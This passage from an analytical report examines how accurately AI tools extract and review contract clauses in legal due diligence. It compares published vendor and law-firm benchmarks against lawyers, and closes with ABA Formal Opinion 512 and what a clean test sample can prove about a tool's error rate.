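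With the untuned search, even a perfect model could have found only 52% of the exclusivity clauses across all 510 contracts, and only 27% of those in the longer contracts. Tuning the search raised these limits to 95% and 91%. If the model then extracted 90% of the clauses it received, the lawyer would get about 86% of all the exclusivity clauses.

Even the follow-up prompt cannot recover a passage that the search missed, because it sends the model back to the same ten chunks. The model can therefore answer "Not found" when the passage is in the contract but not in the chunks it received.

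The firm's worked example shows how a search error could reach a client. After extraction, the firm uses a second prompt to ask the model whether either party can terminate the contract on a change of control. For a clause that lets both parties do so on four weeks' notice, the model returns "Yes - Both parties" with its reasoning and the source text. If there is no such right, the model is instructed to return "No", with "Text Not Found" in place of the source text. It would probably return the same "No" if the contract had such a clause but the search had missed it.

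### How 74% became 95%

Raini and colleagues tested the full process, from search to extracted text, on contracts of 40 to 60 chunks, long enough that the tool could not retrieve everything. They probably used about 25 contracts, since there were 24 cases for governing law and 25 for effective date. The test covered 408 cases across nine clause types.

An answer passed if it contained at least 75% of the labelled clause. This is stricter than Onit's overlap rule, but an answer can still omit an important exception and pass. The truncated liability cap in the earlier example contains 18 of the clause's 29 words, or 62%, and would fail. If the exception had covered only breaches of confidentiality, the same answer would have contained 18 of 23 words, or 78%, and passed.

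The headline figures are average F1 scores. But Addleshaw Goddard's *Harnessing the power of Large Language Models for legal document review*, the web page introducing the study, calls them accuracy, as does Artificial Lawyer's *AG Proves LLMs Can Do Well On Due Diligence*, a trade press report from the week of publication. Accuracy in the usual sense rose from 69% to 92%, and recall from 63% to 90%.

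Average precision was 100% at both the start and the end. When precision is perfect, F1 is higher than recall, so a recall of 90% gives an F1 of 95%. Based on the published rates, the final version failed on about 40 of some 355 clauses, roughly twice the one in 20 that the headline figure might suggest.

The starting point was GPT-4-Turbo, which read the whole contract and answered once. The average F1 rose as the team changed the set-up:

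| Set-up | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole contract, one prompt | 0.74 |
| The same, with the follow-up prompt | 0.87 |
| Ten retrieved chunks instead of the whole contract | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-32K instead of GPT-4-Turbo | 0.92 |
| Keywords added to five of the nine prompts | 0.95 |

More than half of the gain came from the follow-up prompt. That share depends on the order in which the changes are made, and without the follow-up prompt, moving to ten chunks raised F1 by 0.07, from 0.74 to 0.81. Even so, a firm that can't change its vendor's search could still try an accusing follow-up prompt.

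Recall varied widely by clause type. The comparison included two commercial products, an older machine learning extractor and a generative AI tool for contract review.

| Clause type | Starting point | Final version | Machine learning tool | Generative AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | 100% | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Effective date | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Termination for convenience | 48% | 96% | 68% | 80% |
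| Assignment | 73% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Liability cap | 17% | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Licence grant | 60% | 89% | 71% | 61% |
| Audit rights | 43% | 87% | 75% | 49% |
| Change of control | 70% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| Exclusivity | 57% | 80% | 72% | 24% |
| Average recall | 63% | 90% | 76% | 60% |
| Average F1 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The final version did worst on exclusivity and change of control, both of which would matter a good deal to a buyer's lawyers. Adding keywords to the prompt did not help with change of control. The search may not be the main cause, because many of the failures the team examined in the five weakest clause types were fairly straightforward clauses that the model had missed. Raini and colleagues measured retrieval on contracts of this length only with 20 chunks, not ten, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the search and how many from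 the model.

The other two products were at some disadvantage in the test. The machine learning tool had only one pass and used the vendor's ready-made models, although the firm had routinely trained such tools itself. With one prompt, the firm's final version had an F1 of 0.88, just ahead of the older machine learning tool's 0.86. Raini and colleagues describe a well-tuned LLM approach as "close to or on a par with" machine learning extraction, and say its main advantage is that new clause types can be added without labelled examples.

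The generative AI tool often rephrased clauses that the prompt had asked it to copy, and its citations were very incomplete. The test required 75% of the original wording, so a correct paraphrase would fail. The tool's score of 0.72 shows it was a poor fit for this platform, but a lawyer might still have found some of the failed answers useful.

### What the 95% licenses

The team tuned some of its prompts on the contracts it used for scoring. It reviewed the clauses the model had missed, added keywords to the prompts for the five weakest clause types, and scored the same contracts again. Recall rose from 73% to 90% for liability caps and from 65% to 80% for exclusivity. Raini and colleagues say they avoided overfitting, or adapting the tool to the peculiarities of its test set, because the keywords came from their existing search queries and not from the missed clauses.

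That answers only part of the objection. The team had also rewritten its definitions of exclusivity and effective date after studying errors, and it reports no held-out set (contracts kept aside for a final test). The tool would probably do somewhat worse on new contracts. But the keywords added only 0.03 to the average F1, so such tuning is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.74.

The perfect precision deserves less weight. Raini and colleagues report precision and recall separately, but under their rules very little could count as a false extraction. If a contract had no change-of-control clause and the tool returned an assignment clause, which governs the transfer of the contract to someone else, they scored the answer as correct. They also did not penalise extra text alongside the right clause. They chose these rules because a later stage of the platform would filter out irrelevant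 clauses, but a lawyer who read the extractions directly would have to do that filtering.

The test also contained few chances for false extractions. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that the clause was absent in only about 53 of the 408 cases, whereas in real reviews most contracts may lack it. This matters particularly for the follow-up prompt. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, 900 had no change-of-control clause, and for each of these the prompt would tell the model that it had missed something. The team had worried that such pressure would lead the model to invent clauses. They saw hardly any sign of this, but 53 cases are too few to rule it out.

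Recall has a different weakness, because its failures include both clauses the tool missed completely and clauses it cut short. A lawyer who opens the contract at the cited clause can repair only the ones cut short. Raini and colleagues do not say how many failures were of each kind. At 83% recall, the tool would miss or cut short 17 clauses in a deal with 100 change-of-control clauses.

The results therefore support using the tool for a first pass, but not accepting "Not found" for change of control or exclusivity without checking the contract. They also support lighter checks on governing law and effective dates than on the other columns, although this evidence is limited to 24 or 25 cases of each.

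It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to confidential deal documents. Raini and colleagues say that tests on the firm's own data gave similar results, but they publish no figures. They tested only commercial agreements, not leases, employment contracts or finance documents. They also expect tables, charts and images, which are common in deal files, to need different handling. The 95% figure covers only extraction. They describe early work on identifying risks as effective but give no scores for it, although the answers about risk are the ones that would go into the due diligence report.

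Both models, GPT-4-32K from June 2023 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, are now outdated. GPT-4-Turbo did better with ten chunks than with a whole contract, but this may not hold for current models. Onit's 2026 test gave its models the full text.

The firm has since bought tools as well as building them. In March 2025 it adopted Legora, a commercial product that can analyse up to 100,000 documents in parallel. According to Legal IT Insider's *Addleshaw Goddard adopts Legora (ex Leya) for volume doc review*, Legora replaced an earlier generative AI product that the firm had used for bulk review. The article mentions a comprehensive evaluation but gives no error rates, and it does not mention the acquisition platform. Addleshaw Goddard (2025) described using Legora alongside AGPT, its own system for chat and document review, as a "dual-tool strategy". At that point, 95% of the firm's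 people were already using AGPT. The firm has also announced a partnership with Harvey that will give more than 3,400 staff access to Harvey's software, as Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption* reports.

### Pointing lawyers to issues

Linklaters, another large London-based firm, describes a use of AI in which the errors from Addleshaw Goddard's test would be more acceptable. In Artificial Lawyer's *Linklaters’ Approach to AI and Due Diligence*, Greg Baker, a senior lawyer at the firm, says that accuracy is critical but that the goal is sometimes to find "where you need to steer the lawyers". The lawyers then examine the issue themselves. For instance, a private equity client may want to know about anything that could reduce the value of its investment, and the answer may depend on several passages in different documents.

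If the tool only shows a lawyer where to look, finding half a clause is enough, because the lawyer will read the rest. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. An assignment clause may even be welcome when the lawyer asked for a change-of-control clause, since the two often deal with related consequences of a sale. Addleshaw Goddard's lenient treatment of related clauses would suit this use well. It is much less suitable for a tool that writes "Yes - Both parties" in a report, because an omitted exception or a wrong clause can then end up in the advice.

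Misses are serious in both uses, but a lawyer who reads a contract because the tool flagged it for one reason may notice another problem, so some missed clauses will still be found. A lawyer given a table of finished answers has less reason to open the contract at all.

Baker estimates that technology can help with 10% to 50% of the total time spent on a deal, but he gives no error rates. Much of that help is in running the review. Linklaters' own platform, ReportiQ, allocates documents, manages questions between the parties and assembles the final report from a library of vetted wording. The firm can also use generative AI to group the dozens of questions that arrive each week during a deal and remove duplicates, and errors in that work are usually easy to correct.

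Baker also mentions going through hundreds of documents to count a client's leases. This is simple work, but here the tool gives an answer instead of pointing to an issue. If it misses three leases, the total will look as plausible as the correct one.

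## Comparing tools with lawyers: Vals, Onit, Harvey and LegalOn

Addleshaw Goddard scored its tool against a set of correct answers. A client choosing between a tool and a lawyer also needs to know how the tool compares with lawyers, who miss clauses too. Many vendors therefore measure their products against lawyers, and some treat matching them as proof that a tool is good enough. Harvey wanted its review tables to be "as good as the attorneys who will use it", writes de la Roche (2025) in *Contract Intelligence*.

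This standard makes some sense, because a client gains nothing by rejecting a tool that gets 10% of answers wrong if the lawyer who does the work instead also gets 10% wrong and takes a hundred times as long. But "lawyers" can mean anyone from an outsourced reviewer to a senior specialist, and most tests give each of them one attempt, working alone. In a law firm, someone more senior normally checks a junior's first reading before the client sees it. A tool that ties with a lawyer in one of these tests has matched only that first reading, before anyone checks it.

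### LawGeex and Better Call GPT

In 2018, LawGeex, a contract review company, ran an early and widely reported comparison of its software with twenty US-trained lawyers. The lawyers had up to four hours to find the issues in five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Law professors and veteran corporate lawyers had drawn up the list of issues, and an independent lawyer administered the test. According to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018), the "accuracy" figures in the title are F1 scores. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and the software took 26 seconds.

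The lawyers averaged 85%, but their individual scores ranged from 67% to 94%, according to LawGeex's press release *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018). On those figures, the best lawyer tied with the software. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* puts the two best lawyers slightly ahead of it, at 95%. A company that replaced the weakest of these lawyers with the software would gain a lot of accuracy, but it would gain none by replacing the strongest.

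Ken Adams, a contract-drafting specialist who now heads a division of a LawGeex competitor, raises several objections in *Automated Review of Contracts*. A well-run company gives its reviewers a checklist, he writes, but these lawyers had to rely on their own experience. Artificial Lawyer's account mentions a set of clause definitions, so they may have had some guidance. The issues were also very broad. The software got credit for noticing a non-solicitation clause, although a lawyer would need to know whether it bars hiring the other side's staff or only approaching them. Adams also spotted what he considered a drafting mistake in the list made by the experts who set the answers.

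Onit's first comparison, in January 2024, used longer contracts and less senior reviewers. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) gave ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand to junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six LLMs. Each had to decide whether the contracts met the standards in a playbook and find the passages that determined the answer. Senior lawyers reviewed the same contracts, and their majority view served as the ground truth.

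| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1, deciding whether there is an issue | F1, locating it | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 93% | 82% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
| Junior lawyers | 88% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 84% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 5 | $0.25 |
| Claude 2.1 (November 2023) | 72% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2 | $0.02 |

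GPT-4 Turbo and the outsourced reviewers had almost the same F1 score, but the model missed half as many issues and raised more false alarms. Both groups of people and both models were worse at locating an issue than at deciding whether there was one. A supervising lawyer can't easily confirm an answer that points to the wrong passage. Onit's advertised cost saving of 99.97% comes from models that cost two cents per contract, none of which matched the junior lawyers. GPT-4 Turbo did match them, but cost 25 cents per contract. Neither price includes a lawyer's time for checking the output.

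The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than any other group did. On Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.72, the juniors 0.77 and the outsourced reviewers 1. Some "correct" answers were therefore only the majority view among senior lawyers who disagreed, and a junior who sided with the minority lost marks. The outsourced reviewers' consistency is worrying because they missed 18% of the issues. If their answers were as uniform as Martin and colleagues report, they all missed the same ones, and a second outsourced reviewer would have caught none of them.

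### The Vals study

LawGeex and Onit both sold products in the market they were testing. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a comparison that included none of its own products. A group of law firms, including Reed Smith and McDermott Will & Emery, supplied more than 500 samples of the work they wanted AI to do. The samples covered seven tasks: data extraction, questions about documents, summaries, redlining, transcript analysis, chronologies, and research in the EDGAR database. Four vendors entered tools and chose which tasks to attempt.

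The lawyers in the control group did not know they were in a study and received the assignments as ordinary client requests, according to the legal technology site LawSites. This was an improvement on LawGeex's test, in which the lawyers knew they were competing with software and could concentrate on five NDAs. The control group came from Cognia, an alternative legal services company, LegalTechTalk reported when the organisers announced the study. Such companies do legal work outside the traditional law firm, so Cognia's lawyers may not represent the specialists at the firms that supplied the questions.

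The lawyers outscored every tool on redlining, with 79.7%, and on EDGAR research, with 70.1% against 55.2% for the only tool that tried it. They tied with Harvey on chronologies, at 80.2%. At least one tool beat them on each of the other four tasks, including data extraction. Harvey's 94.8% for answering questions about documents was the highest score in the study.

"At least one tool" is a generous test, however, because it compares the best of several products with the average of a group of lawyers. A firm that buys a different product may get worse results. Vincent AI, from vLex, scored between 53.6% and 72.7% on its tasks. The marking may also have favoured software by penalising short answers that a client might well prefer. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 follow-up on legal research, observes that lawyers tend to write short, direct answers, which lose points when they leave out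 elements of the model answer. Vals AI believes that this happened in the February study too.

Vendors could also withdraw after seeing their results, as long as Vals made the withdrawal public. LexisNexis, the legal information company, pulled out of every task except legal research. It told Legal IT Insider that a major product upgrade had made the analysis out of date (*Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*). Vals then moved legal research into the separate October study, and the vendors that had originally signed up for that task chose not to take part, according to Vals AI.

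If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published results will make legal AI look better than it is, though these vendors may have left for reasons unrelated to their scores. Vals presumably had little choice but to let them withdraw, since it tests products only with the vendor's approval. It disclosed the withdrawals, and also that one or more of the October participants are its customers.

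Many commentators concluded from the February results that AI was now better than lawyers. Elevate, which sells legal services and technology, disputes this in *Debunking the Myth* (2025). The founders of Vals were also more careful. One of them, Rayan Krishnan, told Legal IT Insider that people could use a generic AI tool for a one-paragraph summary, but that he would not want his own lawyer using one for redlining "out of the box".

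### Redlining since the Vals study

To redline a contract, a lawyer must find the problems and decide what changes to ask for. Later tests suggest that models are still worse at the second task. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, a 2026 university study, asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect invalid clauses and repair them with as few changes as possible. The models were much better at detecting than at repairing. In RedlineBench, a simulated negotiation test from the law firm Crosby and the data company micro1, the best model met only 50.5% of the criteria attorneys had written.

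Neither test scored a comparable group of lawyers. In April 2026, Ivo, a contract review vendor, ran a test that included only one lawyer, a special counsel (a senior lawyer who is not a partner) at one of the 25 largest US firms. The lawyer, Ivo's product and Claude for Word (running Claude Opus 4.6) each redlined 19 contracts. Three technology lawyers then scored the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

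Ivo (2026) reports average scores of 4.56 out of 10 for the lawyer, 4.52 for its own product and 3.50 for Claude. In a separate announcement, Ivo says its product beat the lawyer on judgement and on surgical redlining (changing no more words than necessary). The lawyer must therefore have scored higher on other criteria, perhaps spotting issues or writing comments.

Ivo calls this an "independent, third-party benchmark" in its press release, but Leong writes in *Independent benchmark study*, on Ivo's blog, that Ivo conducted the research. Ivo also chose the contracts and the competitor, so the test was not fully independent even if the judges were. Only one lawyer took part, redlining for ten hours, so the test can't show how lawyers perform in general. The low scores also show how much a human baseline depends on the marking. Lawyers scored nearly 80% on redlining under Vals's rubric, while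 a senior lawyer at a leading firm scored less than half marks under Ivo's.

In September 2025, the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai tested the related work of drafting new clauses, comparing 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on 30 tasks. The lawyers, who had ten years' experience on average, produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, almost the same as the average tool. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% (22 of 30 tasks) and the best lawyer 70% (21 of 30).

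The tools and the lawyers made different kinds of mistakes. When one task called for a 10% penalty, every tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer typed 9%. Another task required party details from a screenshot, and only the human draft included them all. In the high-risk scenarios, 83% of the drafts from specialised legal tools included a warning about a legal risk, such as a penalty that New York courts might not enforce. The lawyers gave no such warnings. Some lawyers may have seen the risk and thought a first draft was the wrong place to mention it, but a client who received only the draft would not have known about it.

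### How Harvey builds its answer key

Harvey's benchmark, published in November 2025, is the closest of these comparisons to bulk contract review. It covers more than 4,000 data points, each a closed question about a contract, from the name of a partnership to how a fund will share out its money when it closes.

Harvey's lawyers and customers first chose the contract types and the questions that mattered for each. There were 22 questions for a side letter, which varies a fund's terms for one investor, and 37 for the fund's main partnership agreement. Transactional lawyers working under contract for Harvey then answered the questions, and so did Harvey's review tables, the tool being tested. Where the two answers differed, Harvey's own legal researchers decided which was right, and they also checked a sample of the answers that matched. Harvey scored both the lawyers and the tool against the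 resulting answer key, which it now uses to test new versions of the product automatically.

This is an efficient way to label thousands of answers, because staff spend most of their time on the disputed ones. But if both sides make the same error, there is no dispute. Suppose the lawyer and the tool each answer 1,000 questions and each get 100 wrong.

| Outcome | Answers | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
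| Both right | 840 | A sample only |
| Only the lawyer wrong | 60 | Staff check all |
| Only the tool wrong | 60 | Staff check all |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 40 | A sample only |

Staff settle the 120 disagreements correctly. If they also check a tenth of the 880 agreed answers, they can expect to find about four of the 40 shared errors. The other 36 enter the ground truth as correct answers. The lawyer and the tool then each appear to have made 64 errors instead of 100, so each scores 93.6% when its true accuracy is 90%. A later model that answers one of those 36 questions correctly is marked wrong, at least until someone reviews the dispute.

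A lawyer and a model can plausibly make the same error on a contract. Both might overlook a definition thirty pages earlier, or misread an ambiguous question in the same way. Harvey continues to sample both agreements and disagreements whenever it tests a new version, so it should find some of these errors over time. It could also let readers correct for the rest by publishing the size of its sample and the number of errors found. In the example, readers could estimate from four errors in a sample of 88 that about 40 of the 880 agreed answers were wrong. De la Roche gives neither figure for Harvey's sample, and says that the post publishes "key outcomes" and not every result.

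Harvey's staff also ruled on disputes involving Harvey's product, and one published ruling went against the product. Where a lease required the landlord's consent to an assignment, the tool listed both consent and notice as requirements, on the grounds that obtaining consent requires giving notice. Staff preferred the lawyers' answer, which was consent alone. This is some evidence of fairness, but blind rulings or outside referees would be better evidence.

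### Equal scores and different errors

Harvey found that the tool and the lawyers had similar overall scores, and that lawyers working with the tool "routinely" beat either alone by 5% or more, depending on how complex the contracts were. Such a gain can arise in the invented example if a lawyer with the tool settles all 120 disagreements correctly. Only the 40 shared errors would remain, and the true score would rise from 90% to 96%. The score measured against the flawed ground truth would be 99.6%. Shared errors therefore limit the benefit of working together and make the combined result look closer to perfect than it is.

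The 5% is hard to interpret because De la Roche does not say how many lawyers took part, how long they spent or whether the figure means percentage points. The lawyers may also have checked more carefully than they would late at night on a deal. Controlled experiments on lawyers using AI are a better guide to how people use a tool's answers.

His account of the errors is more useful. The models tended to make assumptions about matters outside the contract. When a side letter incorporated terms from a main agreement the model had not received, the model might describe those terms anyway, while lawyers noted that they were missing. Models also read questions too literally, as in the consent example. The lawyers' errors were mostly one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or overlooking a phrase that changed a provision's meaning.

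A model that understands a question usually answers it correctly in every contract, and one that misunderstands it probably repeats the error across contracts. Equal scores for a lawyer and a tool therefore shouldn't be treated as equal risk. Suppose each makes 20 errors in a review of 200 side letters. The lawyer's errors are scattered over many questions and letters, so a partner who rereads ten letters will find about one error and learn little about the other 19. The tool's errors may all concern one question, about a term in the main agreement. A partner who notices one of them can correct all the answers to that question in a few minutes. If nobody notices, the report will be wrong about that term for every investor it affects.

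Repeated errors are therefore easier to catch when a supervisor samples each column, but more dangerous when nobody does. A second tool built on the same model might not help much, for the same reason that a second outsourced reviewer would not have helped in Onit's test.

### LegalOn on absent terms and double conditions

LegalOn, which sells contract review software to company legal departments, did not include lawyers as competitors in *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark covers 11 AI systems and 3,282 pairwise reviews. In each pair, LegalOn's product and a general-purpose model checked the same contract against one of 21 guidelines, and an AI judge chose the better review without being told which system wrote each one. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and LegalOn counted a win only if the result was the same both times.

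LegalOn came first on all 21 guidelines. According to the company, the general-purpose models often found the right topic and then failed to apply the standard:

| Guideline | How general-purpose models went wrong | How often the judge preferred LegalOn to the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant may assign the lease without consent | Accepted any assignment clause | 79% |
| The NDA defines the purpose of sharing information | Assumed that an NDA implies a purpose | 74% |
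| The sponsor of a clinical trial has at least 30 days to review a manuscript | Found the right of review and did not check the period | 71% |
| Each statement of work must be fully executed and must incorporate the master agreement | Accepted a clause that met only one of the two conditions | 61% |

A supervisor can easily miss these errors, because lawyers checking a playbook review naturally look first at the guidelines marked as unmet. If a tool wrongly marks the NDA guideline as met, the mistake is among the results that nobody plans to check, even though the cited passage would show that the purpose is missing. Legal teams using such a tool have good reason to read the passages cited for "met" results whenever a guideline requires a number, two conditions or an explicit statement.

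The failure patterns are believable, but the size of LegalOn's lead is weak evidence about the models. LegalOn's product runs on the same kind of foundation models and makes about 21 separate checks on each contract. Its rivals received the whole contract and every guideline at once and had to answer in a single pass. LegalOn says that most in-house teams work this way, but a team could also send a general-purpose model one guideline at a time. Without a test of that approach, nobody can tell how much of the lead comes from LegalOn's legal expertise and how much from splitting up the work.

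The percentages also measure the judge's preference, not accuracy. The judge considered completeness, evidence and reasoning as well as correctness, so LegalOn could win a comparison in which both answers were right. LegalOn says that legal experts validated a sample of the verdicts, but gives no rate of agreement. Some of its figures also conflict. It says the judge preferred its NDA reviews 2.4 times as often as its rival's, but a preference rate of 74% implies a ratio of at least 2.8.

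LegalOn chose the guidelines, the set-up and the judge, and it uses the results to sell its product. LegalOn's chief executive, Lewis (2026), writes in a sponsored article, *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*, that he does not expect readers to accept a vendor's benchmark without scepticism, and that no benchmark can replace buyers' own tests on their contracts.

### Errors in signed contracts

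The lawyers in these tests usually worked alone on a first attempt. Signed contracts are a different measure of human work, because several lawyers on both sides have often read them. In June 2026 Spellbook, another vendor of AI contract tools, reported drafting issues in 60% of more than 3,000 contracts that 520 organisations had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two decades (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*).

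Many of the issues were minor. Spellbook classed 2.5% as high-risk, meaning they significantly changed the agreement to the disadvantage of at least one party. Most of these were in provisions on payment, liability and dispute resolution. Larger companies averaged 0.85 errors per contract and the others 1.31. Spellbook blames the errors more on long, complex documents than on careless lawyers.

The study supports the view that review by several lawyers is far from perfect, but it doesn't measure how well lawyers read contracts for due diligence. A wrong cross-reference can survive negotiation because nobody thinks it worth reopening the draft to fix it. Spellbook also has a commercial interest in a high count, and what counts as a "drafting issue" is partly subjective.

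The count also doesn't show that AI would have caught the errors, although Spellbook recommends AI review as the remedy. *ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark, tests this kind of final check. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model caught more than 60% of the errors, averaged across error types. The lawyers who missed such errors in real contracts may have done no better.

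### Who should run the tests

Nearly all the recent evidence on contract review comes from companies that sell the tools. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *There is no free benchmark* that law needs public benchmarking that lets anyone see how commonly used products perform. They call legal AI "illegible" because so little of this information exists. Lawyers have a professional duty to understand the risks of the technology they use, and they can't judge how carefully to check a tool's work without knowing how often it fails.

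Their main point is that whoever runs a test makes many choices that affect the result: the task, the documents, the procedure, the measurements, the products and how much to publish. A vendor can make all of these choices to suit its product without falsifying anything. Paxton AI, for instance, advertised accuracy of over 94% on a legal test so easy that models that merely count words get nearly everything right. When academics found that a Thomson Reuters research tool gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of their questions, the company replied that the error rate in its internal tests was 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but the company had not released its own, so outsiders could not check.

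Guha and colleagues find no group that could do the job well alone.

| Who runs the test | Advantages | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | They gain from narrow tasks and flattering averages |
| Law firms and other buyers | Real documents, and knowledge of how lawyers use the tools | They compete with one another, so they keep useful results private |
| Academics | Rigorous methods and no product to sell | Little money, and often no access to the products |
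| Public bodies | A mandate to cover the whole market | Little technical expertise |

Addleshaw Goddard partly fits this description, because it published detailed results for its own tool but gave no error rates when it announced its purchase of Legora.

Vendors have legitimate reasons to test in private. Once the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the test loses its value. Client contracts are confidential. Products also change quickly, and a company can rerun its own test with every release. LexisNexis gave the pace of change as its reason for leaving the Vals study. Vendors also argue that outside tests use unrealistic tasks. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, makes this case for CoCoBench, Thomson Reuters' in-house benchmark. Guha and colleagues reply that confidentiality often prevents vendors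 from seeing how clients use their tools, so vendors may also be guessing at what realistic work is.

Most of these reasons justify keeping the questions secret, but not the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested facial recognition systems since 1994 on images that vendors never see, and it publishes how each system performs. Guha and colleagues would like similar testing for law if a well-funded body would pay for it. If less money is available, they suggest a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, and law firms supply funds and lawyers to mark the answers. If there is even less, they recommend small grants for testing the tools relied on by people without lawyers, who are the least able to test tools themselves.

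Vals already resembles the consortium in that law firms supplied its questions and, in the October study, vendors did not see them. The main difference from the facial recognition tests is that vendors can still withdraw once they know their scores. Law firms could change this by refusing to buy from vendors that do. A firm can also copy the Vals design on a small scale by giving the same contracts to a tool and, as ordinary work, to a few of its own lawyers. It would then know how the tool compares with the lawyers whose work it would replace, and which errors both make.

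## ABA Formal Opinion 512: can a tested sample replace reading every contract?

Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. In one of its examples, a lawyer with a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract after testing the tool on a few.

### What force the opinion has

The ABA is a voluntary association and does not license or discipline lawyers. It publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version, usually by order of its highest court. The numbering is much the same everywhere, so lawyers in Alabama and Colorado both look to Rule 1.1 for the duty of competence. Most rules also have comments. In the version the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) publishes, the comments guide interpretation, but only the text of the rule is authoritative.

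The ABA's ethics committee issues formal opinions on how the Model Rules apply to particular problems. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that Opinion 512 is not binding on lawyers. State bars also issue opinions. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports that these are persuasive but cannot always support discipline. In Georgia, however, an advisory opinion becomes binding once the state's Supreme Court approves it, as the State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026) explains.

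A lawyer who follows Opinion 512 has a respectable argument if a disciplinary authority questions their work, but no guarantee that the authority will accept it. The opinion also doesn't settle whether a client could sue over a missed clause, which is a matter of civil liability.

### The duties that apply

Rule 1.1 requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what a tool can do and how it fails, but they do not have to become AI experts. For contract review, that would include knowing that an empty cell in a table may mean the tool missed something.

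Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision, require managing lawyers to set policies on the use of AI and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them follow the rules. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to outside services and software. Ly's *Legal Ethics and Practical Considerations for Business Lawyers Using AI* reports an ABA panel's view that AI counts as a nonlawyer assistant for this purpose. A partner who lets a paralegal run a review table is responsible for how the paralegal checks it.

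The duty of confidentiality (Rule 1.6) applies as soon as someone uploads the contracts. If a tool learns from what users enter, the client must first give informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. In due diligence, many of the documents belong to the target company and are covered by a confidentiality agreement, so the client's consent alone may not be enough.

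Lawyers don't have to tell clients about every use of AI, but the ABA committee reads Rule 1.4 as requiring them to do so if the client asks or if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the matter. A buyer deciding what to pay for a company would probably want to know that no lawyer had read most of its contracts.

Fees must be reasonable under Rule 1.5, and lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for hours they worked. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) applies this to a review of thousands of contracts. If an outside provider charges for each use of its tool, the lawyer can ordinarily pass on the actual cost, provided the client knows about it. Lawyers can also bill for time spent checking the output, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), so the fee rules do not discourage careful checks.

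States differ more on flat fees. The ABA and Mississippi warn that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI has made the work much quicker. According to NetForLawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), Virginia's 2025 opinion does not require lawyers to lower a flat fee just because AI made them more efficient, as long as the fee remains reasonable.

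### The contract example

In the ABA's example, a lawyer uses a generative AI tool to review and summarise many long contracts. The lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset by reading those contracts and comparing them with the tool's summaries, which the lawyer found accurate. The committee concludes that this lawyer "would not necessarily have to manually review the entire set of documents".

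Under the opinion, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may not leave tasks that require professional judgement, such as advising a client or negotiating, to the tool alone. They remain fully responsible for the work whatever level of review they choose, so a lawyer who tests 50 contracts and relies on the tool for the other 1,950 is still responsible for all 2,000.

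"Not necessarily" also allows for cases in which the lawyer should read everything. The committee does not specify how large the subset should be, how the lawyer should choose it, or how accurate the summaries must be, and it does not require the subset to come from the same deal. A lawyer could read the example as permission to test the tool on ten convenient contracts in January and rely on it all year.

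### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a tool gets a share p of its answers wrong, and that a lawyer checks n answers chosen independently at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the lawyer does find none, the usual way to express the remaining uncertainty is to find the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

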